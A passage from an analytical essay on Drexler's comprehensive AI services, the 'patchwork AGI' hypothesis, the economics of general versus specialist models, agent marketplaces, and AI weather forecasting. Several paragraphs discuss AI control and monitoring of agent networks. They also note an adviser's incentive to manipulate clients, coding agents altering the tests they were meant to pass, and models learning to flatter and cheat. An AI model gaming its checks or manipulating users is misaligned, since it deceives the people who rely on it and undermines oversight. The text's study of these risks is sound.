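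People have to help specify a service because the right answer depends on what they want. If 100 of 10,000 vines are infected, one version of the service might find 95 of them but wrongly flag 495 healthy vines, while a stricter version might find only 80 but wrongly flag 99. Which version is better depends on how bad the growers think it is to flag a healthy vine compared with missing an infected one. Drexler suggests that software trained on what people have written could predict most such preferences, and consult a person when it predicts concern but can't confidently predict approval. People would then have fewer questions to answer, though the growers would still have to settle the ones they disagree on.

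The data stage needs people for a different reason. Nobody knows that the disease has reached a particular hillside until someone looks, and Hayek argued for leaving decisions to the person on the spot because of this kind of local knowledge. A general agent would need the same photographs and laboratory, so this stage does not favour either design.

None of the stages requires software with a standing goal. The training system is finished once it has produced a model, the tester once it has produced results, and the diagnostic service once it has returned an answer. Drexler treats monitoring, which goes on for years, as a series of limited jobs. Someone still has to want the disease kept under control from year to year. In this example the growers do, and much of the argument over CAIS is about whether people can keep that role as the tasks get longer.

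Drexler also separates three ways people can be involved in research: they can take part in the work, guide it by setting objectives and judging results, or monitor it for danger. Taking part can slow the work down, but guidance and monitoring can happen alongside it. He therefore thinks that basic research, such as work on better training methods, could run very fast without losing human oversight. He seems too confident about monitoring. People who watch a process that produces hundreds of designs a day must either check a sample or trust other software to do the checking, and either way they will see a smaller share of the work as it speeds up.

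### Why not one agent that improves itself

An agent that improves itself would have to do everything that an AI laboratory does: propose designs, train them, test them and keep the good ones. Drexler argues that putting these jobs into one system doesn't remove any of them ("Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away") and makes them harder, because the parts must also form a single agent that acts on its own.

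He also argues that the services would come before an agent that improves itself until nobody can control it. In the usual story, such an agent becomes good at building AI before it becomes superhuman at everything else. Developers with a system like that would have an obvious use for it in their ordinary work, and would not need to isolate it and let it rewrite itself.

His third reason is pooled experience. If 10,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day, a central training system can learn from a million miles a day, while a car learning alone would need more than 27 years to drive that far. This is a good argument against the solitary learner that Heylighen also criticised, but not against general systems, since a company can train those on pooled data too.

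Drexler also argues that services are easier to direct. Developers can test a fixed version before releasing it, limit the information each part gets, and have independent services criticise one another's proposals. Competition for efficiency should also keep a service on task, because any work on something else is wasted.

Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a narrow goal, such as playing the best possible game of chess, could lead a machine to turn every resource it can reach into chess-playing hardware. Drexler answers that real tasks come with limits on time, cost and scope. A narrow system's safety therefore comes from those limits, which someone has to set correctly, rather than from the narrowness of its subject.

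Advice is a harder case, because an adviser trained to get results has an incentive to manipulate its client. If a client accepts a plan with probability p, and the plan is worth V if accepted and nothing otherwise, a system trained on results will maximise pV. It will choose a plan worth 7 with a 90% chance of acceptance (6.3 on average) over a plan worth 10 with a 50% chance (5 on average), and it gains from any trick that raises p. Drexler proposes training the adviser on V alone, the value of the plan if the client accepts it. The adviser then recommends the better plan and gains nothing from persuasion. But he concedes that clients choose between advisers, and that competition may reward the most appealing one, a pressure that training a single service does not remove.

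He does not present CAIS as safe in itself. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and thinks services would make a general agent easier to build. So many people want to build one that he expects somebody to succeed unless others actively prevent it.

### Assembled parts against systems trained whole

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that services would arrive before a general agent but did not expect them to stay ahead. In remarks that Robin Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Shah cited recent progress in image recognition and language as evidence that systems trained end to end, from raw input to final output, tend to beat systems assembled from separate parts. He expected a general agent to do better than CAIS at most tasks for the same reason, once someone could build one.

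One reason is that errors in one assembled part carry over to the next. If a speech system has four stages that each get a sentence right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time. Training the stages together lets each one adjust to the weaknesses of the others, and lets the system drop divisions that suited the engineers but not the task.

Drexler had already considered end-to-end training in the report, and accepted that it was powerful but doubted that it could cover everything. He asked what data and what measure of success would train a single system to hold a conversation, drive a car and do AI research. Researchers at the time found it hard to transfer skills even between similar video games. He also thought that separate components could learn things that one task would not teach. For example, a system that learned only from roads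 might rarely see a child chase a ball, while a component that had also learned from playgrounds would have seen it often.

The development of large language models largely settled his question. Their developers found one measure of success, predicting the next piece of text, that works for law, medicine, programming and small talk. Written text also describes children and balls, so one model can learn the playground lesson without a separate component. On this point Shah was closer to the truth. But developers then train the models further for conversation and particular kinds of work, and connect them to search engines, calculators and programs that run code. A model that can do arithmetic unaided still makes fewer errors with a calculator, much as Drexler expected a physics system to benefit from a separate one for mathematics.

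### How few and how large

Hanson, an economist, mostly agrees with Drexler. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he asks how "lumpy" the services will be, meaning how few and how large. He observes that Drexler and his critics agree that people can see and control what passes between services more easily than what goes on inside one, but disagree about efficiency. If splitting up a wide range of tasks is too inefficient, one big service will do them all, and people would have good reason to fear it if it had the wrong values.

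Economists call a similar problem "make or buy". A firm does better to make something itself if the work must fit closely with its main decisions, or if a contract with an outside supplier would be hard to write. Otherwise it does better to buy. Hanson recalls that Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms, and says most scholars no longer expect this, even without regulation. He suspects people make the same mistake about AI, just as beginning programmers overestimate how easy it is to write large software without internal structure.

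By this test, diagnosing the vine disease makes a good separate service. The input is a photograph, the output is the name of the disease, and anyone can measure the accuracy. Advice on whether to replant the vineyard is harder to separate, because the answer depends on the grower's debts, the weather, the price of wine and whether the children want the farm.

The analogy with firms overlooks that a company can copy a trained model for almost nothing, but cannot copy its best employee. One criticism Hanson quotes is that services which need similar abilities may be more efficient as one system. Suppose ten services each need a command of language, which takes 100 units of work to develop, and a special skill, which takes 5. Developing them separately takes 1,050 units, while developing the language ability once and sharing it takes 150. This is roughly what happened with language models,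 and it made the technology lumpier than one would expect from Hanson's argument.

A company can run many copies of a large model as separate services, each with a small job and limited access. But copies of the same model tend to share mistakes, so a service that checks another copy's work is more likely to miss the errors in it. This weakens the safeguard of having services check one another.

### Tools that answer and agents that act

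The independent writer Gwern Branwen had raised a different objection in 2016. He argued that people would not be content with AI tools that only answer questions, because agents would be more useful and more intelligent. A tool has to wait while a person reads its answer and decides what to do, and in a field like high-speed trading that delay makes the tool worthless. An agent can also choose what to look at next, which experiment to run and when to stop thinking, and those choices make its answers better.

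Drexler accepts part of this. He expects people to hand over "tactical" decisions, such as steering a car or launching a defensive missile, where a delay can be fatal. He argues that strategic decisions are different because speed matters less, mistakes are more serious, and a system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person a list of excellent options. CAIS can also include agents, as long as each has a bounded task.

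A lot of work falls between steering a car and planning a war. An agent that writes software may take a thousand small steps in an hour. A person who spent 30 seconds approving each step would need more than eight hours, so in practice people approve the plan, or the result, or whole classes of action in advance. Peter McCluskey, another commentator Hanson quotes, thought human checks might delay a cure for cancer by hours or months compared with a general agent. He could not think of a realistic case where such a delay would give people a strong incentive to use the agent, but he found this one close enough to be unsettling.

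Gwern's argument seems right about tools that only answer questions. It is less decisive against CAIS, because an agent can choose its own experiments and still have a budget, a deadline and a limited job. The remaining dispute is over how long and how broad that job can become before the limits no longer constrain the agent much.

### Long tasks and standing goals

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo broadly agreed that services would become superhuman in many ways before any single system did. But he thought it likely that they would converge on something like a single goal-directed agent, and that Drexler underestimated this. If so, CAIS might describe AI well at first but poorly once it becomes dangerous.

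There are several reasons to expect such convergence, some of which appear in the criticism Hanson collects. Many complex tasks do not break down into parts that separate services can handle. Combining services for an unfamiliar task itself requires a broad understanding of the world. People who insist on parts and connections they can understand may also lose to competitors who do not.

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer, steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. Drexler answers that nobody would develop cancer research as a single task. It already consists of laboratory techniques, data analysis, project management, funding decisions and clinical trials, and the law requires human approval for some of them. Software could do most of this work, a piece at a time, without any system having "cure cancer" as its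 goal.

The reply works for individual tasks but is weaker for coordinating them. Someone has to notice that a failed experiment in one laboratory makes a trial in another pointless, and to remember five years later why the programme dropped a promising drug. Research directors do this now. If software takes over their job, it will have to pursue a single aim for years, and it will be hard to distinguish from an agent with a standing goal. Drexler would leave the top decisions to people, who can take their time choosing between options. That is plausible for one large decision a year, but a big research programme may face dozens every week.

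Agent-like behaviour can also arise without such a director. Drexler acknowledges that a whole economy of services will tend to preserve itself, gain resources and improve its technology, because providers that do these things get more business. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", after the growth of plants towards light, and denies that they amount to a will. This only partly answers Schneider's fear that services could come to act like one agent, because a market without a will can still push human oversight aside if the services that skip it are cheaper and clients do not mind.

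### The forecast in 2023 and in 2026

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after GPT-4 appeared. He thought his general picture of AI had held up well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could adapt it to narrower jobs. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier.

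He conceded more about the claim that a single general system would be harder to build. Language models had shown how one system could have a wide range of abilities, which he thought weakened the argument significantly but not decisively. He also saw them as evidence that general agents were easier to build than he had thought. He still knew of no persuasive case that such agents were more valuable, but he expected people to develop them anyway. He found it worrying that a model with no goals of its own could role-play an agent with dangerous ones.

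The forecast was most clearly wrong about the order of events. In CAIS, general ability builds up as the number of services grows. Instead, general models came first, and by 2026 companies often made narrow services by giving a general model instructions, documents and some further training. A legal assistant and a customer-service program may run on the same model.

Drexler was much more accurate about how people buy and use AI. Companies sell access to their models by the task, by the month or by the amount of text, and other firms build those models into their own products. The models use search engines, databases and ordinary software. AI companies also use their models to do much of the programming for later ones, while people still set the research priorities. This is close to the step-by-step automation he described, except that general models do much of the work he expected specialised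 tools to do.

Drexler's claim that general agents would add little value now looks weak. Companies sell agents that work for hours on whatever a customer assigns, because customers do not want to find, connect and supervise a dozen services for each new job. Most of these agents have bounded tasks, as Drexler recommended, but this does not guarantee bounded behaviour. Coding agents have sometimes altered the tests they were supposed to pass, which is a small-scale version of Minsky's chess problem. Shah also warned about systems that go on learning or planning after release. Present agents do this to some extent when they keep notes from one session to the next, even though the model stays fixed.

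In 2026, the wine growers would need fewer of Drexler's stages. They could show a general model a description of the disease and a few confirmed photographs, and it could attempt a diagnosis the same day. In his terms, the general model is a very broad tile, and for many requests it replaces the system that was meant to develop a new service. The growers would still have to supply the photographs and test the answers. With several thousand labelled photographs, they could also train a small specialist model, but whether that is worthwhile depends largely on the cost of each diagnosis.

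## Patchwork AGI and the cost argument against one general model

The wine growers' choice between a general model and a small one of their own depends on price, and the newest version of the network claim rests partly on such choices. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025, revised May 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general AI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general ability by itself. They give two reasons for taking this "patchwork AGI" seriously. Agents with different skills can do things together that none of them can do alone, and for most tasks the best model costs more than it is worth. These reasons need separate evidence, since the first is about ability and the second is about money.

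### Skills that no single agent has

Tomašev and colleagues thought no model or agent had come close to general AI, because their abilities were so patchy. A model might reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Most models also could not reliably finish software tasks that would take a person three hours. That limit has risen quickly. In May 2026 the research organisation METR, which tracks it, estimated that the tasks Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time would take a person at least 16 hours. As single agents improve, their abilities have fewer gaps for a network to fill.

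In a patchwork AGI, an agent that lacks a skill would delegate the task to one that has it, or to one with access to the right tool. If no agent could do the task, they would split it up, reframe it or work on it together. The agents differ partly because of their scaffolding, the program around a model that sets out which steps to follow and which tools to use. Scaffolding for legal contracts builds in knowledge of contracts and often makes the agent worse at other work, so two agents running the same model can specialise in different tasks.

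The paper's example is a financial report on a company. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, takes revenue, net income and other figures from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends in those figures. Agent A then combines everything into a summary. The group can do financial analysis, which none of its four members could do alone.

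The example is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents may differ only in their permissions. If agent D is the only one that can run code because the others lack access to a computer, agent A could do D's job if given the same access. By 2026 a single agent built on a general model could search, read filings, run code and write the summary. Four agents may still be faster, or more accurate if they check each other's figures, but showing this requires comparing them with one agent that has all their tools.

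Agents also need a common way to find and address one another. Tomašev and colleagues point to the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024 to connect AI systems to data sources, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol. If 50 agents each need access to 200 tools, programmers have to write 10,000 custom connections. With a shared standard, they write one connector for each agent and each tool, or 250 in total. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards could contribute as much to general ability as improvements in the agents.

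How soon a dense network forms also depends on how quickly businesses adopt agents. When firms adopted electricity and computers, they first spent money on reorganising, which lowered their measured productivity, and the large gains came later. The network will stay sparse if agents remain expensive to connect, but if standards bring that cost close to zero, it could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. General ability might then build up slowly, or it might arrive suddenly if a better orchestrator makes the existing agents much more useful together. Tomašev and colleagues think it could happen even without an orchestrator, if agents can find and buy skills from one another.

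They also expect software agents to coordinate more easily than people do. Agents can exchange a lot of information quickly, and one coordinator can deal with every member directly, without layers of managers. The members may also be copies of one model, which makes conflicts between them less likely. But copies share the same gaps and can add little to each other's abilities, which works against the rest of the hypothesis.

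People may belong to the patchwork too. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this could make the idea trivial, since a system that can ask a person for help can already do almost anything. They respond by distinguishing systems by who is in charge. The system still counts as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work while people only do narrow jobs or physical work. If people set the objectives, it is an ordinary organisation that uses a lot of AI.

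Others at Google have made similar forecasts. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) says AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models with more computation, new kinds of AI, AI that improves itself, and coordination among agents. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a summary on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, explains the coordination route by saying that millions of copies of an AGI could form virtual organisations, though coordination losses grow with their number. In this route a single general AI comes first and the group consists of its copies, which reverses the order in the patchwork hypothesis. Franklin is also an author of the patchwork paper, so it and *From AGI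 to ASI* are not independent forecasts, and neither order has happened yet.

### How anyone would notice

Developers can test a single model on a standard set of tasks. A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, and nobody might be looking for it. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a network qualifies if it routinely solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general intelligence. They suggest that monitors track three things:

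- the difficulty of the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can complete;
- how often new combinations of agents produce a new kind of ability;
- whether some agents settle into a stable sub-network that exchanges a great deal of information, which the paper calls an "intelligence core".

They accept that the change may be gradual, in which case monitors should watch the rate of growth rather than wait for the network to cross a threshold.

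Whether a team outperforms an agent working alone can depend on how many attempts the agent gets. Suppose one agent solves 40% of a set of hard tasks at its first attempt, and a team of ten solves 70%. The single agent would solve 99.4% if it had ten attempts at each task, the attempts were independent, and someone could recognise a correct answer. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the team's 70% is not enough to show that cooperation gave it any ability its members lack.

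The definition also limits how long a patchwork AGI could exist. Together, the agents must cover all human tasks, but none can be general enough to do so alone. If individual models improve quickly, both conditions may hold only very briefly, or never. A network could still outperform each of its members after one of them became an AGI, but it would no longer meet the definition.

Monitoring of this kind is still mostly a proposal. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a design for an economy of autonomous agents, discusses the patchwork hypothesis and acknowledges that its own architecture could not detect a patchwork AGI. The architecture monitors individual agents and unusual dealings between pairs of agents, but not the structure of the whole network. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and every pair could look normal while the group acquired a new ability.

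Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that a patchwork AGI already exists, and the May 2026 revision says the framework is meant for a future network of closely integrated agents. In December 2026, ixbt.com reported in *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта* that the researchers concede there is no convincing evidence yet of a system with the breadth and adaptability of general intelligence. They also concede that AGI may come as a single model. The article describes three layers of protection (detection, containment and responsibility), while the May revision has four. The article may be about a newer version, or the journalist may have regrouped the layers.

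### Rules for a market of agents

Most of the paper is about safety. Nobody would have meant to build this AGI, so nobody would have the job of testing it, as with Schneider's megasystem. The main safeguard in the May revision is a controlled market, separate from the open internet, where agents trade and people or software monitor every channel to the outside. Agents would need to pass basic safety tests before entering. Each would have an identity linked to a legal owner and would deposit money that it forfeits if it causes harm. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading if activity rose suspiciously fast. Independent overseers would watch for intelligence cores, and courts, insurers and regulators would hold owners responsible.

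These safeguards cost money. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so buyers who compare only prices would drive the safer agents out of the market. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safe agents charge more. They also consider small taxes on dealings between agents, to discourage spam. A single model that did all the work internally would avoid such taxes, so the measures that make the network safer also reduce its cost advantage.

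In return, they expect, as Drexler does, that messages between systems will be easier to oversee than the reasoning inside a single AGI. That is reasonable for a market whose operator can require a deposit or halt trading, but it doesn't apply to agents that meet on the open internet, where nobody can do either.

### Three premises and a worked example

The cost argument against relying on one general model has three premises:

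1. Most tasks do not need the best model.
2. Specialist systems can do those tasks for less.
3. Sending each task to the right system costs little.

If all three are true, a buyer with many different tasks should use a network of specialists. Tomašev and colleagues argue that businesses often choose a "good enough" model because a leading one is far too expensive for most work. Even if the best models became much cheaper, specialists might still cost slightly less. Progress would then depend less on building one model that can do everything and more on routers, programs that send each request to the model judged best or cheapest for it. On this view, AGI is a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents, rather than a machine.

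The cost argument rests on general economic principles, which an example with invented prices can illustrate. Suppose a general model costs $1.00 per task and always succeeds. A specialist costs $0.10 per task and succeeds 80% of the time. Checking each of the specialist's answers costs $0.05, and every task it fails goes to the general model.

| Step | Average cost per task |
| --- | --- |
| Specialist tries the task | $0.10 |
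| Someone or something checks the answer | $0.05 |
| General model redoes the 20% that failed | $0.20 |
| Total | $0.35 |

The buyer saves 65 cents a task. In general, if the specialist costs s, checking costs c, the general model costs G and the specialist succeeds with probability p, the average cost is

s + c + (1 − p)G.

This is less than G only if s + c is less than pG. In the example, the saving disappears once the combined cost of the specialist and the check reaches $0.80, 80% of the general model's price. If the specialist succeeded only 10% of the time, the limit would be $0.10, and even the cheap specialist in this example would cost more than it saved.

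The cheaper system still sends one task in five to the general model, which accounts for 20 of every 35 cents it spends, or 57%. So the example supports using a general model alongside a specialist, not doing without one. A buyer who wanted to avoid the general model entirely could send the failures to a second specialist with the same price and success rate. If the two failed independently, this would cost $0.18 a task and leave 4% of tasks unsolved. But tasks that one specialist fails are usually harder than average. If the second solved only a fifth of them, 16% of all tasks would remain unsolved.

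### When the check is imperfect

The example assumes that the check is always right, which is realistic for a program that comes with tests but not for legal advice. Suppose the specialist gets 80 of 100 tasks right, and the checker catches 18 of the 20 errors but wrongly rejects 8 good answers. The general model then has to handle 26 tasks, the average cost rises to $0.41, and two wrong answers reach the customer. The buyer saves $59 on the hundred tasks compared with using the general model for everything, but the mixture becomes more expensive if each wrong answer does more than $29.50 of damage. Under these assumptions, the mixture could be acceptable for a shop's product descriptions but not for a hospital's drug doses.

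A router avoids the check by choosing a model before any of them has tried the task. Suppose routing costs one cent per task and the router sends 80 of the 100 tasks to the specialist. The average cost is then $0.29, but nobody notices if the specialist fails on four of those 80 tasks.

Real routers have achieved such savings. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their collaborators released RouteLLM, a router that chose between GPT-4 and a cheaper model, Mixtral. They reported that it kept 95% of GPT-4's performance while cutting costs by more than 85% on a test of conversation, 45% on a test of general knowledge and 35% on school mathematics. The savings depended heavily on the kind of question, as the formula would suggest. But Mixtral is itself a general model, so the result supports the premise that routing is cheap but doesn't show that specialist models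 are cheap.

If the prices of general and specialist models fall together, the specialist still saves the same percentage. According to *Что будет после AGI*, Genewein projects that an intellectual task which takes $1 billion of computation today might need $1,000 in ten years if present trends continue. That is a fall of roughly a factor of four each year. At that rate, the general model in the example would cost less than today's specialist in under two years. The specialist would presumably become cheaper too, since it uses the same chips and benefits from many of the same software improvements.

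The cost of checking may not fall as the models get cheaper, especially if a person does the checking. If it stays at five cents while both models become four times cheaper each year, the mixture costs 12.5 cents after one year, against 25 cents for the general model alone. After two years the mixture costs about 6.9 cents, against 6.25, so it no longer saves money. The cost argument is therefore strongest where software can do the checking, or where so much computation is needed that checking is a small part of the bill.

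### Who pays to develop the models

The example so far includes only the price of each task, not the cost of developing the models. Developing one general model can bring what economists call "economies of scope", which exist when one producer can make several products for less than separate producers could. These economies are large for general models because their developers pay only once for the language ability that most services need.

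A specialist model's development cost is spread over fewer tasks than a general model's. If one costs $2 million to build and its 10-cent price covers only running costs, a saving of 65 cents a task repays the investment after about 3.1 million tasks. Adapting an existing general model is much cheaper, and if it costs $50,000, the same saving repays it after about 77,000 tasks. An association of wine growers that needed 20,000 diagnoses a year would reach that number in just under four years, by which time a better general model would probably have replaced the one it had adapted.

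Developers often make specialists in this second way, through further training or through distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers. These specialists are cheap because somebody has already paid for the large model, so they depend on general models even though they compete with them for customers.

The buyer's saving can therefore overstate the overall saving. Suppose $0.40 of the general model's $1.00 price covers running it, and the other $0.60 repays $600 million of development over a billion tasks. If buyers switch to the mixture, the general model handles only 200 million of those tasks, and each must cover $3.00 of development cost. Its price rises to $3.40, and the average cost of the mixture rises from $0.35 to $0.83 per task. That is still less than $1.00, but $0.48 of the apparent $0.65 saving was money the buyers no longer contributed to development.

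If many buyers switched, developers might spend less on the next general model, and the specialists adapted from it would improve more slowly. Developers could also charge for the right to adapt their general models, so that users of the specialists helped pay for them. Either way, the cost argument does not show that building a general model makes poor economic sense, since revenue from a widely used mixture may pay for it.

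### One model that leads on nearly everything

The most direct opposition comes from *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that responds to a post by Séb Krier, one of the five researchers behind the patchwork hypothesis. Krier argued that people overrate individual intelligence, because most innovations come from cooperation and competition. He added that a "single genius model" would still be limited by computation and by its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

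The essay replies that AI models do not specialise as people do. Their ranking by ability is nearly the same for every task, with the newest models from the largest companies at the top and minor exceptions such as the game of Go. When a company announces a specialist model that beats them at medical diagnosis or legal reasoning, the next general model catches up within months and improves at everything else too. The essay connects this with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a particular field. It concludes that training many different AIs makes little economic sense.

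Its explanation is that people need markets and institutions because they cannot merge. A lawyer cannot copy a doctor's training into her own head, so each learns one profession and they trade services. AI systems might be able to copy what they have learned directly to one another, and then they would have no more need to trade than the two halves of one brain do.

The cost argument can hold even if one general model is the best at nearly every task, because the best model for summarising emails can still be a waste of money for that job. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant should still delegate the typing, because an hour she spends on it is an hour without legal work. That reasoning doesn't carry over to models, since a company can run another copy whenever it has the computing power. The company's choice depends instead on which model does the work with less computation. For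 easy tasks that will usually be a smaller model, though not necessarily a specialist.

Commenters under the essay raise a better objection, that even a very capable model needs information about what a particular employer wants, how the company's software works and what its customers have complained about. One commenter argues that supplying this information already turns the model into a specialist. The author replies that most jobs require little of it, because people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years, and part of that time goes on general professional skills the AI would already have. The author adds that a model could switch between sets of experience as needed.

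This leaves a narrower disagreement over whether a single system will hold the experience for nearly every job at once, or whether one general learner will pick up any job quickly and run as many separate copies that each know different things. The copies may not be able to pool what they learn. If they keep learning after release, their internal settings diverge, and a skill that one copy acquires may not work when moved to another. Copies can pass the contents of their context windows to each other as text, but the receiving window eventually fills up. Companies also will not want their secrets shared with an AI that works for a competitor.

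The critics seem right about context, much of which consists of Hayek's scattered local facts. But they describe a network whose members are copies of one general model with different memories and permissions. This falls between the two positions, because knowledge stays dispersed, as the network view requires, while nearly all the general ability comes from one model.

The economist Daron Acemoglu prefers specialist models for reasons that have little to do with price. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), he argues that the leading laboratories train models to score well on crude measures, such as user approval and the rate of completed tasks. The models then learn to cheat, flatter and give wrong answers with too much confidence. He recommends narrow applications with carefully chosen measures of success. Success is easier to define in a narrow field,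 but a bad measure can still do harm there. For example, a specialist model rewarded for closing customer complaints can learn to close them without solving the customers' problems.

### What buyers and laboratories do

Evidence from 2025 suggests that most companies did not accept the cost argument, which would have led them to spend little on the leading models. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025. Anthropic had 32% of business use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. Models with openly available weights, which companies can download and adapt, handled 13% of the work, down from 19% six months earlier. Menlo also found that customers tended to switch to the most capable new model when it appeared, even though keeping an older one would have saved them money.

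These figures are not decisive, because all three companies sell small, cheap models as well as large ones. The figures also include the most difficult work, such as programming, where a wrong answer costs a lot and buyers have good reason to pay for the best model.

On OpenRouter, by contrast, open-weight models handled about a third of the tokens in late 2025, according to a study the company published that December with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenRouter is designed to let customers switch between hundreds of models through one account, so its customers probably compare prices more than most. Open models are also cheap, so their share of spending was much less than a third. Similarly, the specialist in the worked example attempts every task but receives only 29% of the money.

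Most of those open-weight models are general. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models write code, translate and answer medical questions, as OpenAI's do. So the evidence that buyers choose cheaper models, which is fairly good, does not show that they choose specialists. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) favour teams of models in *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One*, but they also observe that single, highly capable models have become the dominant product line. Their examples, from March 2026 and earlier, come from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

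The large laboratories use routing themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT included a router that sent easy questions to a fast model and difficult ones to a slower model that reasoned for longer. The router failed for part of the launch period, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. Routing may cost little to run, but choosing the wrong model can make the answers worse. Routing also does not require a decentralised network, since OpenAI owned the router and both models.

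Spending on computing is harder to interpret. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. The size of the investment shows they expected enormous demand, and the companies that train the largest models clearly do not think such models make poor economic sense. But a data centre can run a million small agents as easily as one large model, so the total is weak evidence of which will do most of the work. The product lines are more informative. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sell several general models at different sizes and prices, and mostly leave customers to adapt them to particular trades. This is close to the mixture in the worked example, except that a small general model replaces the specialist.

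### Marketplaces for AI without a central owner

SingularityNET, which Ben Goertzel co-founded in 2017, was an early attempt at a patchwork AGI. Goertzel had imagined a World Wide Brain in the 1990s. SingularityNET is a marketplace where developers offer AI services and customers pay for them with a digital token. Services can also pay to use one another, and Goertzel hoped that general intelligence would eventually arise from their cooperation. In 2024 SingularityNET joined two similar projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, but Ocean left the following year. The marketplace has not become a major supplier of AI to businesses, and no general intelligence has emerged from it.

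Bittensor relies more on competition. It consists of subnets, each with its own task, such as running language models or predicting prices. Participants called miners do the work, others called validators score it, and the network pays both in newly created tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware can join, so the network can draw on computers that would otherwise stand idle.

Those payments make the network's prices hard to compare with a laboratory's. If a miner spends 10 cents on a task and receives tokens worth 7 cents, it can charge the customer 3 cents without losing money. The work still costs 10 cents, and existing token holders bear most of that cost because new tokens dilute the value of their holdings. Investors may accept this for years if they expect the token's price to rise, so neither low charges nor a high token price shows that the network produces AI more cheaply than a laboratory.

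Bittensor also has to pay validators to tell good answers from bad ones, because miners earn more if they find an answer that scores well with less effort, whether or not it is useful. A laboratory that runs its own computers doesn't need to check them in this way. Chutes, one of Bittensor's busiest subnets in 2025, used decentralised computers mainly to run open-weight general models such as DeepSeek's, each trained by a single company.

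## Weather forecasting: a global sensor network and a learned model

In weather forecasting, a few large centres have long done most of the computing but depended on measurements from all over the planet, whereas Bittensor spreads computation over many owners' machines. Since about 2022, AI models have begun to take over much of the forecasting centres' computing. They can start from the same observations as the older programs, so weather forecasting shows fairly clearly which parts of a network one AI model can replace.

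### From instrument to forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 member and co-operating states, receives about 800 million observations a day. According to ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026), about 60 million of these pass its quality checks and become available to its forecasting system, most of them from around 90 satellite instruments. The rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys.

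Satellites record radiation and cannot measure air temperature directly. Software can work out temperature and humidity from that radiation because each gas absorbs and emits it at its own wavelengths. Instruments on the ground and in the air help calibrate the satellites and reveal their biases.

The data come from agencies in many countries, including the United States and China. Members of the World Meteorological Organization agreed in 2021 to exchange core weather data freely, because next week's weather in Paris depends on today's conditions over the Atlantic and beyond. These readings are dispersed knowledge in Hayek's sense, but they are easier to pool than most such knowledge because the people who collect them, such as ships' crews, rarely have a reason to hide them.

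Even 60 million observations leave gaps. ECMWF fills them by data assimilation, which takes a forecast made a few hours earlier and corrects it with new readings. Suppose the earlier forecast gives 10°C for some place, with an error variance of 4, and a thermometer there reads 12°C, with an error variance of 1. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate is

10 + [4/(4 + 1)] × (12 − 10) = 11.6°C.

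The combined estimate has an error variance of 0.8, lower than that of either source. The thermometer reading can also improve estimates for places without a thermometer. If the forecast's errors at a nearby spot have the same variance as its errors here, and the two are correlated at 0.5, the same reading raises the estimate there by 0.8°C. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, makes such corrections for a huge number of quantities at once and accounts for the time of each reading. Meteorologists call the result an analysis.

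ECMWF's physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), starts from the analysis and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will develop, on a grid with points about 9 km apart. ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 51 forecasts with small variations to show the range of possible outcomes. National weather services then adjust the output for local conditions, and human forecasters interpret it and issue warnings.

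### How a learned model fits in

Most AI weather models replace only the simulation. They learn from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that meteorologists make by running one modern assimilation system over decades of old observations. Most leading AI weather models are trained on ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*.

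Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS Single 1.1.0*, describe ECMWF's own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). In the first stage of training, it received the state of the atmosphere at two moments six hours apart and had to predict the state six hours later. The training program then adjusted the model to reduce its average squared error. After many rounds of this on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022, the model had learned a function f such that

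x(t + 6 h) ≈ f(x(t), x(t − 6 h)),

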